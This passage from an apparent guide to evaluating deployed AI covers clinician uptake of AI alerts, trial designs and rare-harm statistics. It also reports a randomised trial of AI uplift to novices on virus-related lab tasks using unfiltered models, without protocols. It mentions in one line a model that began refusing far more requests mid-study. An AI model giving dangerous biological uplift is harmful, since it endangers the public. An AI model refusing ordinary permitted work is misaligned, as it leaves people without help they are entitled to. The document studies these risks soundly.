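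The lists overlap, and none of them explains why a particular program failed. They work best as checklists during planning, when an evaluator might otherwise overlook practical questions such as who pays for the nurse.

### Tracing the 80 lost flags

An evaluator starts with the theory of change and chooses the links that look weakest. Here the fidelity check has already found two, the nurse's timely review of a flag and her call to the user. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

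The next step is to log when the software raised each flag, which team received it, when someone opened it, what the screen showed and what the person did next. The logs show that nurses didn't open 40 of the 80 flags in time. Of these, 35 arrived at night and waited in a queue until morning, and 5 went to the wrong team because of an outdated routing rule. Nurses opened the other 40 promptly but closed them without calling anyone, for reasons the logs don't record.

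So the evaluator watches several shifts and interviews the nurses, who say that all 40 flags looked like false alarms. The evaluator then checks each flag exactly as it appeared on the nurse's screen. In 25 of them, the emergency was visible and the nurse misjudged it. In the other 15, the screen showed only the user's latest message. The decisive message, about a numb arm or a missed insulin dose, had come earlier in the conversation, so even a careful nurse might have closed those flags.

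Now the evaluator can compare what happened with the plan:

| What happened | Flags | What the plan assumed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited in the night queue | 35 | A nurse is always on duty | Hire a night nurse or set up an on-call rota |
| Went to the wrong team | 5 | Every flag reaches the nurses | Correct the routing rule, and send an alarm if a flag stays unopened |
| Nurse took it for a false alarm | 25 | Nurses can recognise a real emergency and trust the flags | Cut the number of false alarms, and tell nurses what happened to users whose flags they closed |
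| Lacked the decisive message | 15 | Nurses can see what set off the flag | Show the message that set it off |

The last step is to revise the delivery and measure again. The routing rule and the screen need only small software changes, which could save up to 20 flags. A night nurse would cost much more and would probably save about 26 of the 35, since nurses act on only three-quarters of the flags they open in time. Fixing the screen first would let her act on more of the flags she opens. The 25 misjudged flags may be the hardest to fix, because a manager's instruction won't make nurses trust software that has given them hundreds of false alarms.

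A company that knew only the 60% figure might have sent every nurse on a training course, which would not have helped 55 of the 80 users.

### How clinicians in Kenya came to act on AI advice

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has done several rounds of process evaluation on its AI Consult software, which uses an OpenAI language model to read a clinician's notes and suggest improvements. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but have less training than doctors.

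In the first version of the tool, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined the logs of 258,106 visits with observations and interviews involving 42 staff. The share of visits in which clinicians used the tool rose from 4% to 47% in eight months. The interviews showed that clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar, which helps explain why the share wasn't higher. A clinician who is confident but wrong wouldn't press the button, so the evaluators recommended looking for alternatives to it.

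Clinicians' ratings were much less informative. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs up. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from the same period. Nearly all the advice agreed with local guidelines, but clinicians changed nothing in response to it in 62% of cases.

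The same review gives a reason not to treat acceptance as a measure of safety. Clinicians made changes in response to only 38% of the responses overall, but in 67 of the 115 cases (58%) where the advice included something potentially harmful, the clinician appeared to adopt it at least in part. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result. Still, pushing staff to accept more advice would probably have spread some of the bad advice too.

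Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it ran automatically whenever a clinician finished part of the notes. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up makes the clinician acknowledge a serious problem before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen.

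This let Penda compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups. Most of the software's alerts were sound, but clinicians with the tool were leaving about as many problems uncorrected as clinicians who never saw an alert.

Penda's staff went to every clinic to watch. They found that the software had slowed because many clinicians were using it at once, so advice often came too late, and that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians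 with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of the visits. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the changes, they made 12.7% fewer.

This is good evidence that clinicians responded differently after the changes, but weaker evidence about why. Penda sped up the software and began coaching at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. The margins of error for the 4.3% and the 12.7% overlap, and the benefit for errors in ordering tests was slightly larger before the changes than after. The physicians also judged care from the written notes, which the tool had prompted clinicians to improve, so some of the gain may reflect better records. OpenAI paid for the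 study and took part in the analysis.

The average also hid a group the campaign didn't reach. By the end, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left almost no red alerts unresolved, but those with the highest rates had begun to slip back. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest.

A randomised trial at Penda began four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result is compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear benefit to patients, although clinicians with the tool wrote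 better notes and treatment plans.

One possible reason is that clinicians didn't follow the advice. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% and partly in 57.3%, so fidelity was about 20% or 77%, depending on whether partial compliance counts. Another possible reason is that about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The trial can't show whether coaching would have helped, because it didn't compare clinicians with and without coaching.

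### A fracture detector in Norway

Penda's clinicians could ignore the AI and carry on as before, but at Vestre Viken, a Norwegian health trust serving about 500,000 people, a new tool changed who did what. The trust bought BoneView, software for detecting fractures in X-rays, and began using it in 2023. Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*, followed the project for four years, from purchase to daily use. They carried out 65 interviews, watched meetings, workshops and radiographers at work, and organised their findings using NASSS.

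Before BoneView, patients went back to the emergency room after an X-ray and often waited hours for a radiologist to read it. Now the radiographer who takes the image acts on the software's result. Patients with a likely fracture go to an orthopaedic specialist, most of those with a negative result go home, and doubtful cases wait for a radiologist as before. Radiologists still read every image the next day to catch any missed fractures.

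In the first six months, 1,500 patients went home immediately, saving about 55 days of waiting in total. That is about 53 minutes per patient, if these are 24-hour days and the whole saving went to those patients. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change the software caused. A safety evaluator would also want to count the patients whom radiologists called back the next day.

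The interviews uncovered problems that a test of BoneView's accuracy would have missed. The software took one to five minutes to return a result, and a radiographer might handle 60 X-rays in a shift. The imaging department paid for the software, while most of the benefits went to patients and the emergency department. Radiologists, whose time the project was supposed to save, still had to read every image.

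Severinsen and colleagues shared their findings during the project. When early interviews showed that radiologists doubted BoneView, the trust tested it on 1,600 of its own images, which reassured them. But nobody consulted the radiographers before the launch, although they became the main users. Some complained of new responsibilities without extra training or pay. The evaluators also partly overlooked this group. Their pre-launch interview lists include seven radiologists and only one radiographer. They might have avoided this by drawing the new workflow first and interviewing everyone who appeared in it.

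Severinsen and colleagues found that NASSS was useful for spotting difficulties but didn't capture well how the workflow and people's opinions changed over time. Its categories also overlapped, and each contained so much material that the researchers had to divide it into subtopics.

### Alerts that nobody acts on

Most published trials have been more encouraging than Penda's early trouble with red alerts, which may suggest that staff usually ignore AI. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomised trials of AI with real patients or health workers. They classed 40 as favouring the AI, nine as showing no difference, four as mixed and one as negative. Only 16 of the trials had a low risk of bias, so the share of successes is probably too high.

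In a few of the disappointing trials, the software worked but people didn't respond. One American system, tested over 288,832 clinical interactions, found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records as the comparison did. Clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts, and the quality of care didn't measurably improve.

In Denmark, software listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.7% of cardiac arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Ceccarelli and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear improvement to dispatchers disregarding the alerts. That may be part of the reason, but dispatchers already recognised about nine in ten cardiac arrests without the alerts, which left little room for improvement.

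The review concludes that AI does better when it is part of the workflow than when it interrupts staff with an alert or gives them another score to consider. Penda's experience only partly fits this conclusion. Its red pop-ups were also interruptions, but clinicians began to act on them after Penda made the pop-ups faster and coached the staff. Another trial in the review used machine learning to decide when to nudge doctors to talk with seriously ill patients about their care. The share of patients with such a conversation on record rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Interruptions seem able to work if they arrive at the right moment and ask for something the person can do.

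### People who never use the tool

Organisations that use AI in poorer countries have a common scheme for evaluating it. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), from a think tank that studies global poverty, sets out four levels:

| Level | What evaluators ask | In the emergency-flag example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Does the software flag emergencies? |
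| Product | Do people use the product and come back to it? | Do people tell the chatbot about their symptoms? |
| User | Does it change what users think, feel or do? | Do users decide to seek care? |
| Impact | Does it improve the outcome that matters? | Do more people get care in time? |

The scheme covers far more than a benchmark does, but none of its four rows includes the nurse. The safeguard depends on her, even though she isn't a user of the chatbot.

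*Bringing implementation science to AI*, by IDinsight, a research organisation that works on development programs, makes this criticism more generally. A tool's user may not be the person it is meant to help. For example, a midwife can use an AI tool perfectly to identify high-risk pregnancies, but the women she refers will be no safer if they can't get to the hospital or the hospital has no room for them. A tool can also change the work of people who never use it. Teachers may put less effort into a subject once they believe an AI tutor has taken it over. Finally, a tool has to fit the systems around it. If it flags a patient's condition but the flag never reaches the patient's health record, it is unlikely to help.

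The playbook includes process evaluation among the methods organisations can use at any level, but the minimum for any level doesn't include it. A company could therefore meet every minimum without ever looking at what the nurse does.

IDinsight would require adequate implementation before an impact trial starts. The argument for this is strong when a trial is expensive. With nurses responding to only 60% of flags, a trial of the emergency-flag safeguard would have to be about three times as large. A disappointing result might also lead the company to abandon a good idea because of an outdated routing rule.

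However, the condition could hide poor results. If the company waits until its best clinic answers 95% of flags and runs the trial there, the result won't apply to clinics that never get above 60%. A company could also put off a trial indefinitely by saying its staff weren't ready, while the chatbot kept talking to people with emergencies. The condition therefore makes most sense before launch. Once a product is in use, poor implementation is part of what users are getting, and the company has a reason to measure its effects sooner.

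### What to record, and how to read it

Most companies already record whether people use their products. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) want evaluators to record much more. They describe FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University, which plans to have large panels of people do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. It would log whether participants used or ignored the AI, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its recommendations, and whether they went back to their old way of working. Participants would also report when they got confused or gave up. FRAME would run scripted chatbot sessions on the same tasks so evaluators could compare them with what people did, much as the Oxford researchers compared chatbots alone with chatbots used by the public.

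A related proposal, *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole life of a deployment. It divides evaluation into six stages, each of which produces a document for the next. The first produces the Context Brief that Holmes and colleagues describe. In an illustration set in a school, people worry that teachers and students will let a chatbot make decisions for them. Evaluators turn this worry into something observable, such as whether teachers still review the chatbot's material before using it. They then design a test, run it, analyse the results, explain them to the school, and keep watching for changes.

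Neither design has produced findings yet. FRAME is still developing its infrastructure, and the school is hypothetical. FRAME's remote panels will also be inherently limited, because a person doing a set task at home has no queue of patients and no colleague to pass a flag to.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology designed its ARIA program along similar lines, with model tests, red-teaming and field tests in which people use an application much as they normally would. The pilot used harmless tasks, such as discussing a television series without giving away the plot. Such tasks can show how people talk to an AI system, but not whether a hospital's staff will respond to its warnings.

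Even a complete log needs interpretation, because the same entry can have opposite meanings. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organisations that use AI in health, justice and public services. One of them, the telemedicine non-profit Intelehealth, treats how much doctors edit and override its AI as a sign of how good and safe the AI is. At Penda, by contrast, most of the alerts were sound, so a high rate of unheeded alerts pointed mainly to problems with speed and work habits. Fuletra and You also note that people may stop using a tool because it is hard to use, the model is poor, the content is unclear, or they expected something else.

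An override rate means little until experts have checked a sample of the decisions and counted how often staff rejected good advice and how often they accepted bad advice. The safety review at Penda did this, which is how it found the 67 harmful suggestions that ended up in patients' notes.

### Cost, privacy and convenient explanations

Few companies would pay for four years of interviews like those in Norway. Fuletra and You report that many organisations building AI for social purposes are small and short of time, and that review by doctors or lawyers is slow and expensive. But a useful process evaluation can be fairly small. The interviews about the first AI Consult produced no new themes after the eighteenth of 25. Someone tracing the lost flags would have only 80 cases to examine and could find the routing error from the logs in an afternoon. It makes sense to start with existing records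 and interview people only about what the records can't explain.

Privacy is harder to deal with, because the most useful evidence is also the most personal. An evaluator has to read someone's conversation about their health to discover that a flag lacked the decisive message. Korom and colleagues used only visits by patients who had agreed to Penda's general consent form, about 78% of those eligible, and Penda removed names and other identifying details from the notes. Leaving out people who refuse is right, but it may skew the sample, since people with the most sensitive problems may be the least willing to share their records.

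Staff need protection as well. A nurse who thinks she could lose her job over her answers has good reason to say that every flag she closed looked like a false alarm. The company could let the evaluator see individual records and give managers only the totals, but managers would then be unable to coach individuals as Penda did.

The most serious objection is that process evaluators can always find a plausible story once they know the result. They can credit coaching for a trial's success or blame overworked staff for its failure. In one trial from the review of 54, clinicians saw a computer's estimates of surgical patients' risks, but their predictions of complications hardly improved. Ceccarelli and colleagues describe this as consistent with alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because they get too many alerts. But the clinicians may have read the estimates carefully and learned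 little new.

Evaluators can guard against this by writing down, before they see the outcomes, what they expect to find at each step and what evidence would prove them wrong. They can also change one thing at a time. Penda could have sped up the software for everyone but started coaching in only a random half of its clinics, and would then have known how much the coaching added.

The explanations for the lost flags also need testing. If nurses closed 15 of them because the decisive message was missing, nurses who see the whole conversation should want to call most of those users. The evaluator can mix the 15 full conversations with some real false alarms and show them to nurses who haven't seen them before. If these nurses close the 15 anyway, the explanation is wrong, and a new screen won't help.

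## Outcome evaluation with comparison groups

A process evaluation can explain why 80 users missed out on a nurse's help, but not how much good the nurse does when she calls. In the emergency-flag example, 339 of every 1,000 people with emergencies seek care after her call. If 60% would get timely care on their own, as the earlier sample-size calculation assumed, about 203 of the 339 would have gone anyway, and the safeguard makes the difference for the other 136. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

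To find the 136, an evaluator needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the safeguard. Nobody can observe it, because a user either gets a call or doesn't. Evaluators estimate it from other people or from an earlier period, and the estimate goes wrong if those people or that period differ in some other way:

observed difference = effect of the safeguard + difference that would have existed anyway

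Suppose users can opt in to nurse calls, and the company compares those who do with those who don't. People who opt in may worry more about their health and go to hospital sooner even without the calls. The company would then mistake the effect of their caution for an effect of the safeguard.

### Five ways to build a comparison

| Design | What it assumes | When an AI deployment allows it |
|---|---|---|
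| Randomised trial | Chance alone decides who gets the system, and one person's access doesn't affect another's result | The company controls access for each user or site |
| Staggered rollout | The order in which sites start is unrelated to how their results were already changing | The company can't launch everywhere at once |
| Difference-in-differences | Without the system, results in both groups would have changed by the same amount | Some sites get the system and similar ones don't |
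| Interrupted time series | The earlier trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at the same time | The company launches everywhere on one day and has long records |
| Regression discontinuity | People just above and just below a cut-off are alike | The software acts when a score crosses a fixed threshold |

Randomisation makes the unwanted second term in the formula zero on average. A randomised trial can still mislead in the emergency-flag example, because all flagged users share the same nurses. If only half the users have the safeguard during the trial, the nurses' queue is half as long as it will be after a full launch, so they answer faster than they will then.

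The company could avoid this by randomising whole clinics, but it would need more data, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of emergencies per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between clinics. With 50 emergencies per clinic and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98. The trial that needed 186 emergencies per group now needs about 370.

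A trial also withholds the safeguard from people who may be in danger. This is easiest to justify when the company has too few nurses to serve everyone, since a lottery is then a fair way to choose who gets the safeguard.

In a staggered rollout, everyone gets the safeguard eventually. Three of twelve clinics might start each quarter, while the others serve as the comparison until their turn. If the company draws the order at random, this is a randomised trial. If it starts with the most enthusiastic clinics, their results may have been improving before they got the safeguard. Some standard calculations compare clinics that have just started with clinics that started earlier. If nurses get better with practice, the earlier clinics are still improving, and this comparison makes the safeguard look less useful than it is.

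Difference-in-differences works when the company didn't choose the sites at random but has data from before the launch. Suppose the share of people who miss timely care falls from 40% to 27% at clinics with the safeguard, and from 42% to 39% at clinics without it. The estimated effect is a reduction of 13 − 3, or 10 percentage points. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is valid only if they would have moved in parallel without the safeguard. An evaluator can check whether they moved in parallel before the launch, but not whether they would have continued to.

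If every clinic starts on the same day, evaluators can only compare outcomes with those from before the launch. This design is called an interrupted time series. For example, if the share of patients missing care had been falling by half a point a month, stood at 40% at launch, and was 30% three months later, the old trend would have brought it to 38.5%. The estimated effect is therefore 8.5 points, not the full 10-point drop. The design is risky for AI products because developers change them so often. If the chatbot's underlying model also changed in the week of the launch, nobody can tell which change helped.

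The last design suits any safeguard with a threshold. If the software scores each message for danger and flags those at 70 or above, users who score 69 and 71 are probably much alike, but only those who score 71 get a call. Comparing them shows what the call achieves for borderline cases. It gives little evidence about the call's effect on users who score 95, who may need the nurse most.

In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) recommend randomisation where it is ethical and affordable, and offer designs like the others as fallbacks. They warn against relying on silent deployment, in which the software runs in the background and nobody sees its output. A silent run can show how accurate the software is and how many alerts staff should expect, but not whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the alerts. Penda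 Health addressed this by comparing its silent alerts with visible ones.

Poursoltan and colleagues explain that even accuracy becomes hard to interpret after launch. If an alert leads staff to prevent the event it predicted, the prediction looks wrong in the records. A company that judged its software by those records might withdraw a safeguard that was working.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

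*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest published test of whether AI gives beginners a potentially dangerous practical skill. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the test in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, using tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

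The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI. Participants then worked alone on five tasks with low-risk materials. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

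Several features protected the comparison. The researchers blocked AI tools on the internet group's computers and phones, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers had also registered completion of all three "core" tasks as their main outcome in advance. Four people in the internet group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

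Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task:

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
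| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but most favoured AI. To look for a smaller effect, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a substantial hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). They added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned ones, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered one would be.

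They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes the sixth step of a task has usually completed the first five, so a few capable people in one group can raise its score on many steps. Still, in the model that accounted for this sequence, the probability that AI had helped people get further was between 81% and 96% for each task.

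One result was statistically significant by the usual test. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without. This per-protocol result may be biased because it excludes people who missed more sessions, although the two groups lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12). The researchers also made several comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance.

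### The same generation of models on a screen

These results surprised people because the models had done well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One of the trial's researchers cites this figure in an essay for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

Beginners also did well with AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, usually did one task, either with or without AI. Most of the models dated from the first half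 of 2025, as in the laboratory trial.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The gain is still large, and on three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

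The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 0.253 and the best model alone scored 0.492. The Oxford study of medical advice also found that models did better alone than people did using them. The main exception was the test Humanity's Last Exam, on which the novices scored 0.278 and the best model 0.211. That exception is doubtful because a few participants had found the questions posted online.

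On a long virology task in the same study, novices with AI did no better than those without, scoring 0.534 against 0.582. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to find the right source, the part of the task where AI helps most. If so, evaluators can unintentionally hide the benefit of AI by giving the comparison group material that AI would have helped people find.

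The trial's records suggest an explanation for the gap between screen and laboratory results besides the obvious one, that beginners lack manual skill and a chatbot can't supply it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, 2026) examines the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the cloning task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do on a computer.

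The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several items, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, the AI group would have had about 25 successes among its 77 people, or 32% instead of 16%.

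That projection is optimistic, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. The trial therefore measured the effect of AI help as it was in mid-2025, and a repeat with current models could well find a larger one.

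### What a null result rules out

A finding of "no significant difference" can mean the treatment does nothing or the study was too small to tell. The confidence interval helps separate the two. In the Active Site trial, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

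The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Even so, the result showed that many experts' forecasts for the AI group were much too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists expected 30% and 40%. Only 4 of the 77 beginners with AI succeeded, so the true rate for such beginners is unlikely to be above about 13%.

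The researchers didn't test trained biologists, people with months to practise, or chatbots connected to specialised biology software, so the result doesn't cover them. Hong and colleagues add that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong, so more practised users might have got more from the same models. However, the tasks were probably easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain any materials, and used models without safety filters.

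The usual way of reading trials also suits medicine better than safety testing. Regulators can refuse to approve a drug when a trial finds no clear benefit, so a small trial does little harm. But when a trial of a dangerous AI capability finds no clear effect, a company may treat that result as grounds for releasing the model. Smaller and noisier trials are more likely to produce that result.

A company could reverse the burden of proof by deciding beforehand how much extra risk it would tolerate, then releasing the model only if the trial rules out a larger increase. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority design. Suppose the company would tolerate any increase short of a doubling in the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The Active Site trial would fail this test because its interval includes a doubling. If AI made no difference, a trial would need about 220 people in each group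 to have an 80% chance of passing, nearly three times as many as the Active Site trial had.

### Where AI trials go wrong

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of this sort, in fields such as biology, computer security and education. Only one worked at an AI company, and most were in the United States. The most AI-specific problem the interviewees described is that the model can change during the study, sometimes without notice. One interviewee saw the same model begin to refuse far more requests and could not return to the earlier version.

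How much this matters depends on who gets the new version. If all participants with AI get it at once, the comparison remains fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing product. This happened in Active Site's trial, where participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final weeks. If only some participants get the new version, the AI group no longer receives a single treatment. Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers keep a fixed version available throughout a study.

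It is also hard to keep the comparison group from using AI, because anyone can open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can't easily get the drug elsewhere. Interviewees suggested separating the groups, supplying computers that block AI, and letting participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty. Paying participants for good results makes the task more realistic but also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

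An AI-free group may also be the wrong comparison, because AI is now built into search engines and office software, and few people go without it. Comparing a new model with the previous one is more realistic. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final results after about 4.4 hours, so it was roughly 1.8 times as fast.

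That design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also carries a risk that one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called the "boiling frog" problem. If each new model raises people's success at a dangerous task by 20% over the last, four releases about double it, although no single trial finds a large effect. A company can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet-only results from 2025.

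*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines under five principles. The principles concern whether the study measures the skill it claims to measure, whether AI caused the difference between groups, whom the result applies to, whether the statistics support the claim, and whether outsiders can check the work. Under the guidelines, researchers should use a fixed model version where they can and state which people, tasks and systems their findings cover.

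The guidelines also set a stricter P value threshold for new claims about cause and effect, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The cell culture result among regular attenders, with a P value of 0.025, would not meet it. The stricter threshold also requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. It sensibly guards against false claims that AI makes people more productive. In tests of dangerous skills, however, it guards against false alarms, when missing a real danger may do far more harm. For these tests, the guidelines' preference for reporting the size of an effect with its interval is more useful, because it shows decision-makers how large a danger is still consistent with the data.

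The guidelines describe program evaluation as much less rigorous than these trials and closer to a before-and-after comparison, even though program evaluators have run randomised experiments for decades, including the Illinois study of foster care that Senator Moynihan cited. Program evaluators could have warned AI researchers about most of the problems in this list, but not about treatments that modify themselves.

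### Harms too rare to count

Some harms are so rare that even a perfect trial would probably record none. Zero events is still informative, and a short calculation shows how much. If each use of a system causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

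After 3,000 uses without harm, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the risk per use is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes three million harmless uses. In the Active Site trial, if none of the 77 people with AI had succeeded, the upper bound on their success rate would still have been about 4%, which isn't reassuring if thousands of people might try.

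Comparing two rare risks takes even more data. By the formula used earlier for the nurse, a trial would need nearly 24 million uses in each group to detect a rise from one harm per million uses to two.

The 3/n rule also depends on conditions that AI systems often break:

- Somebody has to notice the harm. If the company learns of only one in ten deaths that follow bad advice, it needs 30 million uses to support the same bound.
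- The uses have to resemble future ones. Three million harmless questions about coughs say little about chest pain.
- The uses have to be independent. A single fault in an update can affect thousands of conversations on the same day.

Deliberate misuse violates both of the last two conditions. An attacker keeps trying until something works and then uses it again, so the attacker's messages are not a random sample. Three million ordinary conversations without an attack therefore put no useful limit on what an attacker could do.

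A popular chatbot may get three million uses in a day, so a company can obtain a tight bound on accidental harm soon after launch, but only by exposing three million people to the risk. It makes sense to widen access in stages, from 3,000 uses to 30,000 and then to 300,000, and to look for harm before each step. Even the final bound may allow for many injuries, since a risk of one in a million means 100 people harmed daily at 100 million uses a day.

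### Substitutes for the harm itself

The worst outcomes are rare, so evaluators usually measure something more common that they expect to correlate with those outcomes. These substitutes fall into three main kinds.

Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a flag that a nurse opened six hours late for a user who had already called an ambulance. If there are 100 late flags for every death, counting late flags gives 100 times as many events and an estimate about ten times as precise. This works only while the ratio stays the same. If managers start blaming nurses for late flags, nurses may stop reporting them, and the number of recorded near misses will fall while deaths stay the same.

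Intermediate outcomes are earlier links in the theory of change, such as users reached or, in the Active Site trial, laboratory steps completed. Measuring them reveals effects that a final pass-or-fail measure misses. The final measure is still needed because a person can complete most of the steps toward making a virus without producing one.

Simulated exercises replace the real event with a safe imitation. The whole Active Site trial was one, and so are staged flags that test a nurse's judgement. The main weakness of these exercises is that designers have to choose one route to the harm. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed that finding no effect on that route doesn't rule out an effect on others.

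Studies of AI for diagnosing skin cancer mostly measure substitutes, such as technical accuracy, rather than effects on patient care. Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), in *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, searched for studies that reported anything beyond technical accuracy. They found 33, after excluding 389 publications that did not. Of the 33, 28 measured outcomes such as doctors' confidence, speed of work and willingness to use the software. Only one reported an observed effect on how doctors treated patients. With AI help, doctors in that study would have removed 84 harmless moles instead of 104, and they still caught every melanoma.

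Measuring only confidence can make an intervention look successful when it hasn't improved accuracy. In one study in the review, adding explanations to the AI's advice raised doctors' confidence by 12.3% and their trust in the system by 17.5%, but their diagnoses were no more accurate than with AI advice without explanations.

Ocker-Serger and colleagues also describe an older technology, photographing a patient's whole skin to track changes. Its widespread use among high-risk patients led to more biopsies without a proportional rise in the melanomas found. Many of the patients biopsied didn't need the procedure, but an evaluator who assumed that closer examination saves lives might see the extra biopsies as progress.

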